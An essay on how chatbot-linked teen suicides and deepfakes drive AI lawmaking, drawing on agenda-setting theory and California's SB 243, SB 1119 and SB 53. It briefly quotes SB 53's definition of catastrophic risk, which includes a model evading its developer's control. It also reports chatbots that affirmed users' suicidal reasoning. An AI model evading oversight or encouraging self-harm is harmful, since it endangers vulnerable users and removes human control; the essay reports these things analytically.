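# How chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes set the AI regulatory agenda

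## How an incident can put a problem on the lawmakers' agenda

In April 2025, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, ArcaMax reported. His parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and campaigned for state rules on chatbots. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law named after their son. The law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

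Adam's Law is an incident-driven law, one whose timing or content can be traced to a particular incident. Since 2024, such laws have included some of the fastest AI legislation anywhere, and most have responded to teenage suicides linked to chatbots or to sexual deepfakes of celebrities and schoolgirls. Political scientists explained how such laws come about long before chatbots existed, by studying cases such as oil spills, hurricanes and crime waves. Their ideas also underlie a current dispute over whether these laws distract lawmakers from less visible and possibly much larger dangers of AI, or give governments the means to deal with them.

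### Why attention is scarce

In political science, the agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. The list is short because lawmakers have limited time. According to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), the US Senate sat on 128 days and the House of Representatives on 113 between 3 January and 31 August 2026. In that period, 34 public bills on all subjects combined became law.

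State legislatures mostly have less time. Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions* counts four states, including Texas, whose legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and nine with full-time legislators. An average session lasts 120 days, according to Williams of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2024) gives an average of 1,250 staff for the legislatures whose members work closest to full time and 160 for those whose members work furthest from it. The staff counts date from 2015, but the gap is so wide that it probably remains. A legislature with 160 staff for all subjects is unlikely to write a technical AI law from scratch.

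California has one of the better-equipped legislatures, but its attention is still limited. Capitol Weekly's *Chart of 2026 bill volume of California legislative committees* lists 1,846 bills introduced in 2026 and 57 standing committees to examine them. Micheli (2026) explained that each member may introduce at most 35 bills in a two-year session, down from 50 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate. A member who introduces a chatbot bill therefore has one fewer bill to use for other problems. Lawmakers also make many of their decisions in a rush. CalMatters counted about 1,200 bills that the legislature passed in 2024, nearly 1,000 of them in the final days.

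### Focusing events, policy windows and bursts of change

Lawmakers cannot attend to every problem at once. In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, later argued that Kingdon's idea was too broad, and he repeated the argument in a 2018 workshop paper. Birkland's narrower 1997 definition is now the standard one, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes it in full. Under this definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or reveals that harm may come. The harm is or could be concentrated on a definable place or "community of interest", and policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

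Adam Raine's death fits this definition, though a little awkwardly. The community of interest is parents of teenagers, who live everywhere. He died in April 2025, but the public and lawmakers learned of his death when his family sued later that year. With AI harms, the focusing event may often be the disclosure, such as a lawsuit or a viral post, rather than the injury itself.

Birkland included "potential" in the definition because nobody can predict how much attention an event will draw. Most disasters bring little more than a brief rise in coverage. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings, which repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law because opposing camps fill the debate with rival accounts of the problem. They also cite research finding that a single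 event rarely leads to legislation and that experience has to accumulate first. The Raine case is typical in this respect too, since the mother of a Florida teenager had already sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, over her son's suicide.

Birkland's theory predicts that lawmakers will act early on AI harms that have identifiable victims and a date, probably after the second or third such case. Lawmakers have to learn about slower harms, such as a gradual loss of jobs or privacy, through statistics, which usually takes longer. An accident with a powerful AI system could count as a focusing event for the largest risks even if it injured nobody, because Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a possible future harm.

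An event gets a problem noticed, which is still some way from a law. Kingdon's larger theory deals with the rest of the distance, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, give a clear account of it. Kingdon rejected the textbook order in which officials identify a problem, experts devise solutions and politicians choose the best. Instead there are three "streams" that run more or less independently:

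- The problem stream is the competition among problems for attention, and focusing events belong here.
- The policy stream is the slow work of specialists, legislative staff and interest groups on proposals, which they revise until the proposals look workable, affordable and acceptable.
- The politics stream is the willingness of those in power to act, which depends on the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who won the last election.

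A policy window is the short period in which a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable political conditions come together and a law can pass. Most windows close without a law passing. Attention moves on faster than anyone can draft a sound law, so the proposals that succeed usually existed already. As Kingdon put it, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

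The theory implies that an AI law passed after an incident will often have been drafted before it. For example, two state senators introduced California's first chatbot law, SB 243, in January 2025, three months before Adam Raine died, and it gained wider attention after his death, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Kingdon would also expect the law to fit the incident poorly at times, because it was drafted with other cases in mind. If nobody has a finished proposal for addressing a risk, he would expect the window to close without a law, even after a frightening incident.

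Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at policy over decades. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, describes long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. It rests on a distinction between issues handled by specialists and issues handled by politicians, which Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Thousands of issues can go forward at the same time so long as each stays within its own community of specialists, where change comes in small steps. Congress and the president take up high-profile issues one or a few at a time. When an issue moves from the specialists to the politicians, newcomers get involved, people start to describe the issue differently, and each sign of interest attracts more. In the United States in the late 1960s, for example, press coverage of crime, public worry and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress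 passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

If this theory is right, AI law should change little for years, and then many places should take up similar bills at once. American institutions encourage this pattern because campaigners who fail in Congress can try the states, and those who fail in the states can try Congress. The theory also implies that if top-level politicians handle only a few issues at a time, one issue may keep another off their agenda. But it also implies that institutions created during a burst of lawmaking tend to remain after the public loses interest, and officials can keep using them.

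### The harms and systems in question

A companion chatbot is an AI system built or used for continuing, human-like social conversation. Character.AI offers chatbots with personalities to talk to. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, but this definition also covers it because some people treat it as a confidant. Legal definitions differ in how far they extend beyond products designed for companionship.

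A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person, made or altered with AI. Sexual deepfakes are a type of non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a person, real or AI-generated, shared without that person's consent.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use the amount of computation that went into training instead. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of frontier models, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. This threshold may become outdated as a proxy for capability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the state's technology department must advise every year, starting in 2027, on whether to update it.

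The same law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot linked to a hundred suicides, one at a time, would fall outside the definition because the deaths would not occur in a single incident, so California law separates the visible harms from the catastrophic ones.

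### Who can make the rules

In the United States, Congress can pass laws that override state law on the same subject (pre-emption), and states may legislate where Congress does not. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, found that Congress had held many hearings on AI but that none of the many bills introduced had progressed far, while federal agencies used their existing powers and plaintiffs went to court. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions, and California's attorney general told OpenAI of "serious concerns" (Fortune, 2025). In the European Union, the European Commission proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the Council of member governments must both approve. These laws can bind all 27 countries, as the AI Act of 2024 does. The process takes years, which leaves time for additions. Sharma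 notes that the first draft of the AI Act only required companies to tell people about emotion-recognition systems, but the final text banned them in workplaces and schools after civil society groups campaigned. In the United Kingdom, Parliament legislates, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 against online platforms. Campaigners have fewer institutions to approach in Britain than in America, but a British government with a secure majority can usually pass the laws it supports.

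### Two rival claims about the consequences

Critics of incident-driven AI laws say that they crowd out larger risks. A testable version of this claim is that when a legislature takes up visible AI harms after an incident, catastrophic risks get less committee time, fewer bills or weaker laws than they would have without the incident. Crowding out is plausible because the two subjects can compete for the same people. In California, for example, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that examined SB 53 and also co-authored Adam's Law with two others.

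Evidence for the claim would include a drop in frontier-model bills and hearings in the sessions busiest with chatbots and deepfakes, sponsors who dropped frontier bills to carry chatbot or deepfake bills, or negotiators who traded away frontier provisions to save a child-safety bill. If frontier bills held steady or multiplied in those sessions, with the same legislators behind them, that would count against it. Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret because nobody can observe directly what the legislature would have passed in a year without chatbot deaths. SB 53 lost its requirement for independent audits, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the committee's analysis attributes those cuts to opponents' objections. They support the claim only if attention to other harms helped weaken the bill. Bills that succeed are just as ambiguous as evidence. The day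 before signing Adam's Law, Newsom signed laws on independent evaluators and auditors of AI, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

A more suspicious explanation is that "crowding out" is deliberate. Cairney and Zahariadis trace the phrase to older studies of power, in which influential groups kept important disputes off the agenda by filling the debate with lesser ones. Showing that this is happening with AI would require evidence of intent, such as a company citing its support for a chatbot law as a reason to reject rules on frontier models. OpenAI's support for Adam's Law, which Lecher reports, is not enough by itself.

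Defenders of laws passed after visible AI harms argue that these laws build regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, powers, information, institutions and precedents that let a government regulate a risk. They claim that officials later use this capacity on catastrophic risks, and would otherwise have lacked it or acquired it later. This could be true even if the laws also crowd out attention to catastrophic risks, because the loss of attention would appear within a legislative session or two and the gain in capacity over several years.

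The best evidence that regulating chatbots builds capacity to oversee frontier AI would be traceable reuse, such as an investigator hired for chatbot cases who later examines a frontier developer, a court ruling on a chatbot that settles who is liable for a larger accident, or a reporting channel that officials extend from chatbots to frontier models. Similarity between the laws is weaker evidence. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* says Adam's Law requires risk assessments before release, incident reports and independent audits, all of which would be useful for frontier models. But SB 53, the frontier law, came a year earlier and already had incident reporting, so the chatbot law may have borrowed from it. Reports also go to the attorney general under Adam's Law but to the Office of Emergency Services under SB 53. The capacity claim would be doubtful if the two offices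 never share staff or findings, if the new powers go unfunded or unused, or if governments build their frontier oversight separately from the start. The number of laws passed would not settle the matter because, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it.

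## Why some AI harms win attention and others do not

Far more events meet Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event than reach a legislature. *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (AI Incident Database, 2023) is a translated newspaper report about a Belgian man's suicide. The database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, lists the death as incident 505. Most people who follow the news could probably name only a few of the 504 incidents before it.

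Some harms stay obscure despite years of campaigning by experts. Critics in the United States have long objected to software that is supposed to read people's emotions from their faces. The AI Now Institute, a research group, questioned its scientific basis in 2019, and the institute's co-founder repeated the criticism to a House committee in January 2020. In 2022, more than 25 organizations wrote to the video-call company Zoom, urging it to stop exploring the technology. Sharma found only one substantive discussion of the subject in Congress after the 2020 hearing, and President Biden's long executive order on AI did not mention it. A job applicant whom such software marks down may never find out, which leaves reporters without a known victim or a specific event to describe.

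### Recall and dread

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they asked whether the letter K appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people said first, because "king" and "kitchen" are easier to think of than "ask" and "bake", but K is more common as the third letter. The shortcut usually works, since common things tend to be easy to remember. It fails when something other than frequency, such as heavy news coverage, makes an event memorable.

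Anyone who has read about Adam Raine can recall a death linked to a chatbot. There is no similar case to recall of terrorists engineering a pandemic with an AI model's help, because this has not happened. Hiring software may well have rejected people unfairly many times, but few people can recall an example.

Another psychologist, Paul Slovic, studied why people fear some hazards out of proportion to the deaths they cause. Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were, and found that many of the ratings rose and fell together. One cluster, which they called dread, combined a lack of control, deadly and possibly catastrophic consequences, and an unfair distribution of benefits and risks. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings of risk followed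 expected deaths more closely.

Strong fear can also make people disregard how likely a harm is. In one experiment described in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), people read a vivid description of a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water and said how much they would pay to remove it. The amount did not change when the risk was ten times larger. In another, people asked for as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful but not dangerous electric shock as to accept a certain one.

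Dread alone cannot explain which AI harms get attention. An AI-assisted pandemic or an AI system beyond human control has nearly every quality in Slovic's cluster, and to a greater degree than a companion chatbot, yet these risks did not reach the agenda first. Ease of recall probably explains why, because fear is hard to sustain without an example. A serious accident with a frontier model would provide one, and the arsenic experiment suggests that people might then pay little attention to how likely another accident was.

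### One victim and many

Adam's Law is named after a boy, and charities and campaigners have long preferred using a person's name and photograph to giving a total. The best-known evidence for this preference is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). In its first experiment, 121 people at a Pennsylvania university each earned five dollars for filling in an unrelated survey, then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter gave statistics on hunger in Africa, and the other had a picture and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

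Those figures come from the half of the participants who read only the letter. The other half first read a short lesson explaining that people tend to react more to specific victims than to statistics. After the lesson, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, but gifts in response to the statistics barely changed, at $1.26. In a later experiment with 159 people, Rokia's story again raised more than the statistics, $2.38 compared with $1.14. A letter that combined the two raised only $1.43. If legislators behaved like these donors, a parent who added national figures to a child's story would weaken the testimony.

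However, the finding has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues, and classes it as failed. Maier and colleagues estimated the effect at zero to three decimal places. Even at the upper end of their margin of error, the type of victim would explain only 0.3% of the variation in responses. In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of just 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. Maier and colleagues reanalyzed those results, adjusted for journals' tendency to favor positive findings, and put the correlation at 0.002.

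Named victims matter in politics because their families can sue, testify at hearings, give interviews and lend a name to a bill. Nobody can do this for a harm known only as a statistic. These practical advantages are a safer explanation for AI laws than special sympathy for named victims.

### How repetition makes a risk seem larger

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein described what happens when many people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. Talk about the risk makes examples easier to recall, so the risk seems more likely and more people talk about it. This loop keeps going because some people know little about the subject and reasonably treat other people's alarm as information, while others have doubts but hide them because they would lose approval by disagreeing.

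Kuran and Sunstein imagine a resident of Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State where buried chemical waste became national news in 1978. At first she thinks the press is overreacting, and she finds neighbors and newspaper columns that agree. As the coverage grows, she finds fewer of them and starts to wonder what she has missed. Eventually she joins in, which leaves the next doubter with one fewer person to talk to. Kuran and Sunstein call this gradual loss of dissent an "unavailability cascade".

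Kuran and Sunstein also coined the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start or steer such a loop. These people pick out striking incidents, attach memorable comparisons to them and pass material to journalists. Often, a group supplies information to members of Congress, who then hold hearings where the group testifies in front of reporters. If a law follows, the group gets new chances for publicity. Businesses use the method too, for example by publicizing the most extravagant damages awards when they want limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein think that many of these campaigners, perhaps most, sincerely believe what they say.

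One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples concerns suicide. American news outlets used to report every December that suicides rise over the holidays, but the rate was not unusually high then, and in some years it was slightly below normal. Some of the information came from suicide hotlines, which raise money at the end of the tax year. Publicity about suicide can also prompt more suicides. But they do not condemn the hotlines, because the money raised may prevent more suicides than the publicity causes.

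The theory predicts that few people will openly express doubts on a subject like chatbot deaths. A legislator who questions whether a chatbot caused a child's suicide may have to do so in front of the child's parents, so it is hard to tell from a near-unanimous vote how many members were convinced.

However, true beliefs can spread this way as easily as false ones. Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns often overcome public apathy about long-neglected problems, and that the same social pressure can keep a serious danger out of discussion. Evidence that concern about chatbots snowballed is therefore not evidence that it is exaggerated. Finding out whether it is requires comparing the concern with the number of people harmed. Kuran and Sunstein wanted governments to make such comparisons routine, through cost-benefit analysis, peer review and a public website on the size of different risks.

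### Whether stories beat evidence with legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that tested whether legislators respond to a moving story and ignore a briefing. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, inviting them to a webinar on AI that December. They wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random.

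Some versions of the email contained a story, one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another about the growing competition between the United States and China. Other versions offered neutral, factual information from experts, with a fact sheet. A control version gave only background on the organization and a link to its website. The Schiffs also varied the subject, with some emails covering the economic and geopolitical consequences of AI and others its social and ethical consequences. They recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

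Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those who received the control email, and expert information worked about as well. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 legislators had responded to the control email, 13 in every 100 would have responded to a story. Social and ethical subjects drew as much engagement as economic ones, among both Republicans and Democrats. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more overall. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were also significantly more likely to engage with both stories and expert information.

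Because the emails were assigned at random, the difference in engagement very probably came from the emails themselves. The experiment does not support the belief that stories beat evidence, and it fits just as poorly with the belief, common among AI specialists, that legislators mainly need more expertise. The Schiffs were surprised that stories did so well.

Clicking a link doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and in some offices an assistant may have done the clicking. The study also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when most legislators had little reason to hold firm views on AI. The Schiffs defined a story broadly enough to include rivalry with China, which has no individual victim, and a wrongful arrest, which is serious but less grave than a child's death. A story like Adam Raine's might have drawn far more clicks than a fact sheet.

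Incident-driven laws could still be consistent with this result if legislators hear stories more often than evidence. In the experiment, each legislator received one email, so stories and evidence got equal exposure. But when a family sues a chatbot company, newspapers and television repeatedly carry the story to every legislator at no cost to the campaigners, and voters bring it up at meetings. A briefing on biological weapons reaches only the people who open it. Stories could therefore dominate the agenda even if each one is no more persuasive than a piece of good evidence. If so, advocates worried about less visible risks would gain more from repeatedly putting their evidence in front of legislators than from searching for a more frightening anecdote.

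Other experiments suggest it matters who tells the story. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, reported on five randomized trials by researchers at Penn State, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to policymakers about substance use. Policymakers clicked on the attached fact sheet significantly more often when senders described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. Emails that told someone else's story did no better than a plain one and sometimes did worse. Elizabeth Long, who led the study, thinks a secondhand story may seem inauthentic. This is not a firm rule, since the Schiffs' stories were secondhand and still worked. But it would help explain why a bereaved parent can get further with legislators than an advocacy group speaking on the parent's behalf.

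There is also some evidence that politicians are more interested in statistics and public concern about a problem than in news stories or rival parties' attention to it. According to Poliscidata's *Why Politicians Click*, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg found this when they compared politicians' interest in the four kinds of information. An incident can still influence politicians indirectly, by changing what their voters worry about.

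### A death that led to no comparable law

The Belgian man's death is a useful test of these ideas because it was as vivid as the later American cases but had much less effect. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* relays the newspaper La Libre's account. The man, a father of two in his thirties, had grown increasingly anxious about climate change. For six weeks he talked to Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai app, which almost always went along with his reasoning and promised to stay with him "forever". He suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity, and when he shared suicidal thoughts, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive if not for the chatbot, and his psychiatrist agreed.

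Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalization, reacted at once. He spoke to the family and called the death "a grave precedent". He also set up a working group to propose changes to the EU's draft AI Act, according to the report in the AI Incident Database. The company began to direct users who expressed suicidal thoughts to prevention services. But Europe passed no law on companion chatbots comparable to California's. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe needs conversational liability for AI harms* argues that a gap remains, because the AI Act bans manipulative systems but leaves open who is responsible when a chatbot that imitates a caring relationship does harm.

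Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager whose mother sued Character.AI, was 14. Lawmakers can restrict what children use without telling adults how to live, so a child's death suggests a law that few people will oppose. Setzer's mother also spoke under her own name, whereas the Belgian widow stayed anonymous. The Belgian case therefore lacked what Kuran and Sunstein call an "availability entrepreneur". Lawmakers there had nobody to invite to a public hearing, and reporters had nobody to call when the next chatbot story broke.

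The lawsuit mattered too, perhaps because it made the story easier to report. It contained transcripts of the boy's chats, as the legal scholar Henry Fraser notes. La Libre's journalists had also read and quoted the Belgian man's conversations, but any reporter can quote a court filing. A lawsuit also produces new events, such as the company's reply and the judge's rulings, and each is a reason to tell the story again. A press commentary translated on LessWrong, an online forum, complained that there was barely any background information about the Belgian case. It also mentioned an open letter about the rapid development of AI, which thousands of people were signing at the time. General alarm about AI may have drawn attention away from the Belgian man's death.

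It is harder to say whether having a bill ready explains the different outcomes. California had SB 243 within months of the Setzer lawsuit. But the EU was already negotiating a much bigger bill when the Belgian man died, and Kingdon would have counted that timing as lucky. The EU seems to have lacked a finished proposal on companion chatbots to add to the bill. Michel would also have had to persuade many other governments.

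Two cases are too few to tell so many explanations apart, especially since the Belgian death came first and first cases rarely lead to laws. The lawsuit and the named parent look most important because they kept the story in the news. The victim's age is hard to separate from both, since a parent is the natural person to bring a lawsuit when a child dies. A better test would be an adult's death followed by a public lawsuit and a family campaign, in a state where a chatbot bill was already pending.

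### What individual deaths reveal about the size of the risk

None of this attention depends on how many people chatbots actually harm. A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million in October 2025. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on them at all, the expected number of deaths in a year would be:

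800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000

That is nearly 1,400 deaths a week. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by 1%, 720 more or fewer of them would die each year. With a billion users, there would be 90,000 suicides a year, and a 1% change would mean 900 more or fewer deaths.

The inputs are crude because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of humanity, and few are young children, who very rarely die by suicide. At the US rate of about 14 per 100,000 per year, 112,000 of the 800 million users would be expected to die by suicide each year, and a 1% change would mean 1,120 more or fewer deaths. Under any reasonable assumption, tens of thousands of users would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT were harmless.

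OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI described such conversations as "extremely rare" and gave only percentages. Çelebi reported the first estimate as more than a million people a week. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is much more likely to be quoted in a speech.

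The estimate is also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges. When real cases are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the cases flagged, even if the system catches most of the real ones. If it wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, that would be 400,000 people, a third of the 1.2 million it flagged in total. Any cases the system missed would make the true figure higher.

The figure also does not measure harm, since a suicidal person may get a good answer. OpenAI reported that its model at the time responded as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the other 9% does not imply that the model handled about 100,000 people a week badly.

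Suppose that lawyers and reporters uncover 20 suicides with disturbing chatbot transcripts. With tens of thousands of suicides expected each year, and perhaps a million suicidal users a week talking to a model that sometimes responds badly, 20 such cases would be unsurprising even if chatbots did not raise the suicide rate, so they cannot prove that it has risen.

They cannot rule out a large effect either. If chatbots caused 720 extra deaths a year, the public might still hear of only 20, because some families never look at the chat history and others do not want publicity. Official statistics would not settle the question. Chance alone would typically move an annual total of 72,000 suicides by about 270 (the square root of the total), so an extra 720 might be barely detectable if nothing else changed. But suicide rates often shift by several percent for other reasons, which would easily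 hide a 1% effect.

Prevented suicides are even harder to see. Someone who calls a helpline because a chatbot suggested it has no reason to sue, and no legislator will name a bill after that person. The cases that reach lawmakers therefore all suggest that chatbots cause harm, regardless of whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to. Companies could produce better evidence by giving a new safeguard to a random half of their users first and comparing how the two groups fare.

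Individual cases can still justify a law. A transcript may show that a chatbot never mentioned a helpline to a suicidal teenager, and lawmakers can require companies to fix that without knowing the effect on the national suicide rate. Even if chatbots prevented more suicides than they caused, it would be worth preventing the ones they caused. But lawmakers can't tell from a few cases whether chatbots deserve more of their limited time than other AI risks.

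## From teenage suicides to chatbot laws

Sewell Setzer died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports her allegations that the company lured her son in with addictive design and inappropriate material, and that the chatbot urged him to "come home" seconds before he died.

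California's SB 243 came about three months after the lawsuit. Garcia called for its passage at a press conference with Padilla, its author, and testified for it at several hearings. The bill probably existed because of her son's death. Its contents resemble her complaint, since it covers chatbots that can keep up a relationship over many conversations and requires reminders that they are not human.

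New York's legislature put rules for AI companions into the state budget in May 2025, and they took effect that November, according to AlgeriaTech. SB 243 came into force two months later, so Padilla's claim that it was the first law of its kind is doubtful. Lawmakers in both states had started work on their rules before the public had heard of Adam Raine.

### What changed in August 2025

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that leaked Meta rules allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, according to LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health*. Twelve days later, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over their son's death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents. They also argue that OpenAI could have prevented this, because it already had technology that blocked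 requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In a court filing that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give harmful replies in between, and it can make a person already at risk worse.

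Padilla wrote to every California legislator about the Raine case that August. The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate passed it by 33 to 3 the next day. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October.

SB 243 passed just over two weeks after the Raine lawsuit, but the lawsuit is unlikely to have changed the date by much. The legislature was about to finish for the year, so the bill needed a vote by mid-September in any case. The lawsuit may have widened the margin or made a veto harder.

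The publicity did not produce a stricter bill either. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, at first opposed SB 243 but supported it after amendments that drove away some of the bill's early supporters. Two child-safety groups, Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, decided the bill's authors had conceded too much to the industry, LAist reported, and backed a rival bill.

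The leaked Meta rules had the least visible effect on the text of SB 243. The law restricts sexually explicit images and statements that tell a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but a "sensual" chat could contain neither. California closed that gap a year later in a different law.

### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in California, with exceptions for customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice devices. Levi, McTigue and Slawe (2025), in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, set out its main duties:

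- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is artificial.
- The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to a crisis service for users who express suicidal thoughts.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must issue a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
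- From 1 July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report covers its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it issued, and the office will publish the data.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Most of these duties concern what a company tells users. A company could comply by displaying the reminders and keeping a suicide protocol, and still sell a chatbot designed to make a lonely teenager feel loved. The protections for minors also depend on the operator knowing the user's age, which gives a company some reason not to find out. The required protocol could fail to stop a companion chatbot from speaking to a child about suicide, although Garcia said when Newsom signed the law that this would no longer be possible.

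### The bill Newsom vetoed

The child-safety groups preferred a rival bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It passed the legislature in the same week as SB 243, according to Bloomberg Law's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025). The bill would have let companies offer companion chatbots to children only if the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming them, for example by encouraging self-harm.

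That is a very demanding test for a language model. Developers can make a harmful reply rare, but they know that models sometimes behave in ways they tried to prevent, so some harm is nearly always foreseeable. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a total ban on minors using such products. Supporters of strict rules reasonably reply that a company unable to make a product safe for children should not sell it to them. The disagreement is partly about how much chatbots help teenagers, and neither side had much evidence on that.

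### Adam's Law

In 2026, Bauer-Kahan and Padilla worked with a third legislator, Buffy Wicks, on what became SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Bauer-Kahan said in a statement from Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026) that Raine's death was "not an edge case". The legislators almost certainly had his death in mind when they wrote the bill.

The veto and the prospect of voters deciding the matter directly also pushed the bill forward. The veto had left Bauer-Kahan's proposals unused, and SB 1119 builds on several of them. In a letter to senators, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended, but welcomed the subject's return to the legislature after proposals for ballot initiatives. Raine's death gave the bill its name and much of its urgency, but some bill of this kind would probably have appeared in 2026 anyway.

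SB 1119 passed in final votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, the California State Senate reported. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is much more intrusive than SB 243. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An operator that allows children to use the chatbot must also publish a child safety policy that explains those steps.

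Children's accounts must also come with default settings that only a parent with a linked account can change. These settings limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and stop the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations.

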